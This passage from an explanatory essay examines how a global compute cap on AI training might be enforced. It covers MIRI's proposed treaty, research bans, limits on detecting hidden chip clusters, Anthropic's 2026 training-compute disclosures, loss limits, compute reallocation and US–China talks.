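The same ban would give governments considerable power over researchers. States would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, and the technical body could change what was prohibited. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that rule is compatible with the American right to free speech. A 1979 case about a magazine's plan to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb might have tested it, but the government dropped the case.

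Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse the agreement to strengthen authoritarian rule. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest limiting the authorities' powers, making their work transparent and putting several countries in charge. Yet the two governments with the most control over the system would also oversee disputes about it, so a smaller state would have little protection.

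The comparison also depends on somebody building a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. MIRI's stronger argument is that the restrictions would prevent extinction. People who think superintelligence is distant have less reason to accept either argument, since they would have to put up with surveillance now for protection they may not need.

If the research ban fails, surveillance would have to grow, and Scher and colleagues say it might eventually have to include consumer computers. They doubt that this is possible and regard it as morally undesirable. The research ban is therefore partly a way to avoid inspecting people's homes, though whether it is less intrusive depends on how well it works.

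### Breakout and a halt to chip production

A state could also break the agreement openly, for example by expelling inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in 12 days. The agreement gives states five days to respond to an inquiry about a suspected violation, so a large part of the run could be complete before a response was due.

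The agreement would try to make this harder. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables that a violator would have to replace before training. The Executive Council could also require equipment for switching chips off remotely, though secure versions may take years to develop. Other states would know exactly where the consolidated chips were if they decided to disable them. A state that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could try to ensure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

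Others would rather stop AI chip production altogether. A factory for advanced chips is harder to hide than a data centre. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes halting production as simple because so few companies are involved.

Scher and colleagues keep a production ban as a fallback in case inspectors can't track new chips or prevent smuggling. They prefer monitored production because people could use the chips for medicine, science and existing AI services. The Executive Council could cap annual chip production to limit the danger of breakout.

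A production halt would keep the stock of chips from growing but wouldn't remove existing chips. Even if half of them failed each year, a threefold yearly improvement in methods would make the rest 1.5 times as useful for training as the whole stock had been the year before. A production halt would therefore also need a research ban and a search for existing chips. Destroying those chips as well would delay a breakout longer, but countries would lose the AI services that run on them.

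### Gains that a training cap does not count

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it do more computation when it answers a question. OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made this approach prominent. The cap would count the training that teaches a model to reason this way, but not the inference that follows. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to cover work on better inference algorithms too, but that wouldn't stop someone from running an existing model for longer.

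Inference can also be cheap enough to escape notice. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A register of clusters above 16 H100s would reveal little about activity on that scale.

Inspectors at monitored sites could distinguish inference from training, but they would find it much harder to tell harmless inference from prohibited AI research. Scher and colleagues considered this manageable because it was not clear that the models of August 2025 could substantially advance such research. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. An agreement signed today would have to decide which existing models people could still run, and inspectors would need to examine what those models were working on.

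## 2026: how small a training run can be policed

The proposals of 2023 to 2025 relied on inspectors finding any cluster large enough to break the cap, but none worked out how small a cluster had to be for inspectors to miss it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) gave an estimate. That December, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that most of its recent models had taken less computing to train than outsiders had assumed.

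### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, including MIRI's draft agreement and the Compute Pause Button, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. They sorted the proposed measures under three tasks: supervising the chips inspectors know about, bringing every new chip under supervision, and finding undeclared existing chips. For each task, they asked whether the measures would still work as the cap fell and smaller clusters could exceed it.

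Inspectors would already be watching every chip at registered sites, so lowering the cap would add sites and raise costs but create no new technical problem. As a last resort, they could still cut the power. Tracking new chips would keep working as long as only a few factories can make them, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. If the cap were low enough, simpler chips from a secret factory might be enough to break it, but the factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

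These conclusions assume that governments would fully carry out the supervision MIRI proposed. They could do so without waiting for on-chip controls, because inspectors, cameras and a building-wide power switch need no new technology.

As the compute cap is lowered, the first task to fail is finding undeclared chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can identify it because its cooling plant is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Power records also become less useful for finding smaller sites, because many more data centres draw similar amounts of power. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, about what 100 H100-equivalents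 need.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that undisguised sites are mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to find below that. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of satellite images. Its program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where detection stops working. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that outside researchers don't know about. On the other hand, satellites detect heat and buildings, so the limit depends on a site's power, at about 10 megawatts, rather than its number of chips. As chips become more efficient, a site of that size will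 hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Accounting for existing chips

Sales records would help inspectors find the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to owners in China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

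Inspectors would need to know where the chips are as well as who owns them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare the rest, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records. If tracking of new chips worked from then on, inspectors would need to search for existing ones only once.

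### The cap that detection alone could enforce

A larger undeclared cluster can break a cap sooner. The table uses MIRI's assumptions that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Detection if nobody disguises the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mostly possible | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
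| 1,000 | Much harder | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |

In one year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellites and power records could therefore be nearly enough to enforce a cap above that level, since a violator would need a larger site or more than a year. Two of the eight proposals, Aguirre's and Miotti's 2025 plans, have caps that high. Both would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵, although Aguirre and Miotti had each discussed much lower figures in 2023.

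Inspectors relying on detection alone would have to find every cluster of more than about 32 H100s to prevent a year-long training run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Satellites could not find clusters that small, so a low cap depends mostly on tracking chips from the factory and accounting for those already sold.

The accounting would have to be very thorough. Suppose inspectors traced 99.9 per cent of the 20.2 million chips and the remaining 20,200 were as fast as H100s. Those could fill two clusters of 10,000, or more than 600 clusters of 32. This is a worst case, because missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and some would be broken or idle. Anyone who tried to buy thousands of them would risk meeting an informant. But a few dozen chips could already be in one place, and they could do more as training methods improved.

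### How much computing the leading models need

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some models that had advanced the state of the art, and many had taken considerably less, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that can be detected, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months.

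A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which detection could enforce, would have allowed most of these models. Enforcing a cap low enough to prevent them would require a nearly complete register.

For ordinary regulation, McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. He also wanted rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

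Other evidence suggests that progress has become faster. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

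Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when training becomes more efficient. The figures do not separate the two causes, so they do not show that the compute needed for a given capability is now falling seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once while catching up on compute. If so, a cap would have prevented part of the fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that the philosopher Toby Ord wondered whether the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but noted that the test used little data.

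METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence about methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Even the lower figures suggest that a cap would have to fall faster than MIRI assumed.

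### Whether the disclosures undermine a cap

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figure very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post's example was Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Plan A's authors considered this safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

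Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan was describing most Claude models, and that the strongest probably took more compute. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. He thought a model of that level would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP with the better methods found since. The correction is fair, but it doesn't solve the detection problem, because 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months in the 16-bit arithmetic Nesov used.

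A stronger reply is that the final training run is only a small part of the work of developing a leading model. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have produced most of the recent gains. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost around $100 million, or about one per cent of Anthropic's spending that quarter. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but developers also need large amounts of compute for experiments.

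A secret group with 10,000 chips would therefore find it much easier to repeat a training run whose method it already knew than to invent the next method. How much protection this gives depends on whether new methods stay secret. Under Plan A, the group could read the method in a publication, while MIRI would ban the research that produces it, but theft would defeat either approach.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that some new algorithms may appear only at larger training scales, so progress could slow considerably if a lack of compute kept developers from reaching those scales. He acknowledged that METR foresaw no such bottleneck. He also noted that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed without a compute shortage holding it back, which rules out the strongest versions of the argument.

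### Limits on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring the result of training instead of the computing used. He recommended perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a shared measure. Developers would agree on "common limits" and not cross the first one until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which ones (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

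Unlike a compute cap, a limit on a model's loss would not have to be lowered as pretraining improves, because a developer with a better method would reach the limit with less compute. But although an inspector can count chips, they can't determine a model's loss without access to the model. A loss limit therefore suits companies that cooperate and would do little against a secret project.

Kaplan mainly objects that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss (about 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

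A limit could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

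Developers could also manipulate their loss figures, and equally good models can have different losses. Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Davidmanheim explained that this lowers the loss per token, so Anthropic would appear closer to a common limit than OpenAI even if their models were equally good. Testing everyone on the same text and counting loss per character would remove that difference but would not prevent deliberate manipulation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observed that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would do badly on ordinary text and so could stay within the limit. They still considered a loss limit better than nothing, and useful alongside other measures.

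### Moving compute away from research

As an alternative, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026), proposes restricting the share of its computing that a company uses to make AI more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, recording the hours used, the person or program responsible, and the model and data involved. They would classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share for capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

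This would cover the experiments that a cap on single training runs misses. The company could keep earning money from its chips, which makes the plan easier to accept than a shutdown. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They said a year would most likely not be enough, and wanted governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

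Classifying work as capabilities research is the difficult part. Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss dangerous work. Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research could really be using 21. A company that left the scheme could also quickly move its chips back to research. Like a loss limit, the plan applies only to companies whose chips the auditor knows about.

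### Political support

People who run AI companies now support slowing down, which was not the case when Yudkowsky wrote in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By mid-September, leaders of OpenAI and other companies had joined him in making commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Anthropic has since published figures on how it divides its compute and, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, promised to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. According to Nesov, it has also delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027. But these leaders want development to continue more slowly under supervision, and none of the measures amounts to the indefinite halt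 that Yudkowsky proposed.

The American government prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

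The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but not on a compute cap. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Neither government announced a limit on training or inspections of the other's chips.

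Sceptics can argue that such talks are far from what a low cap requires. Each government would have to open its data centres, including military ones, to inspectors from its main rival. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, and they warned that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections might stop an agreement before any technical limit did.

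The new figures on training compute make a treaty harder to trust, because a government may believe its rival could train a leading model on 10,000 hidden chips. That belief also gives the government more reason to want a chip register soon, since inspectors would later have to trace every chip sold before the register exists.
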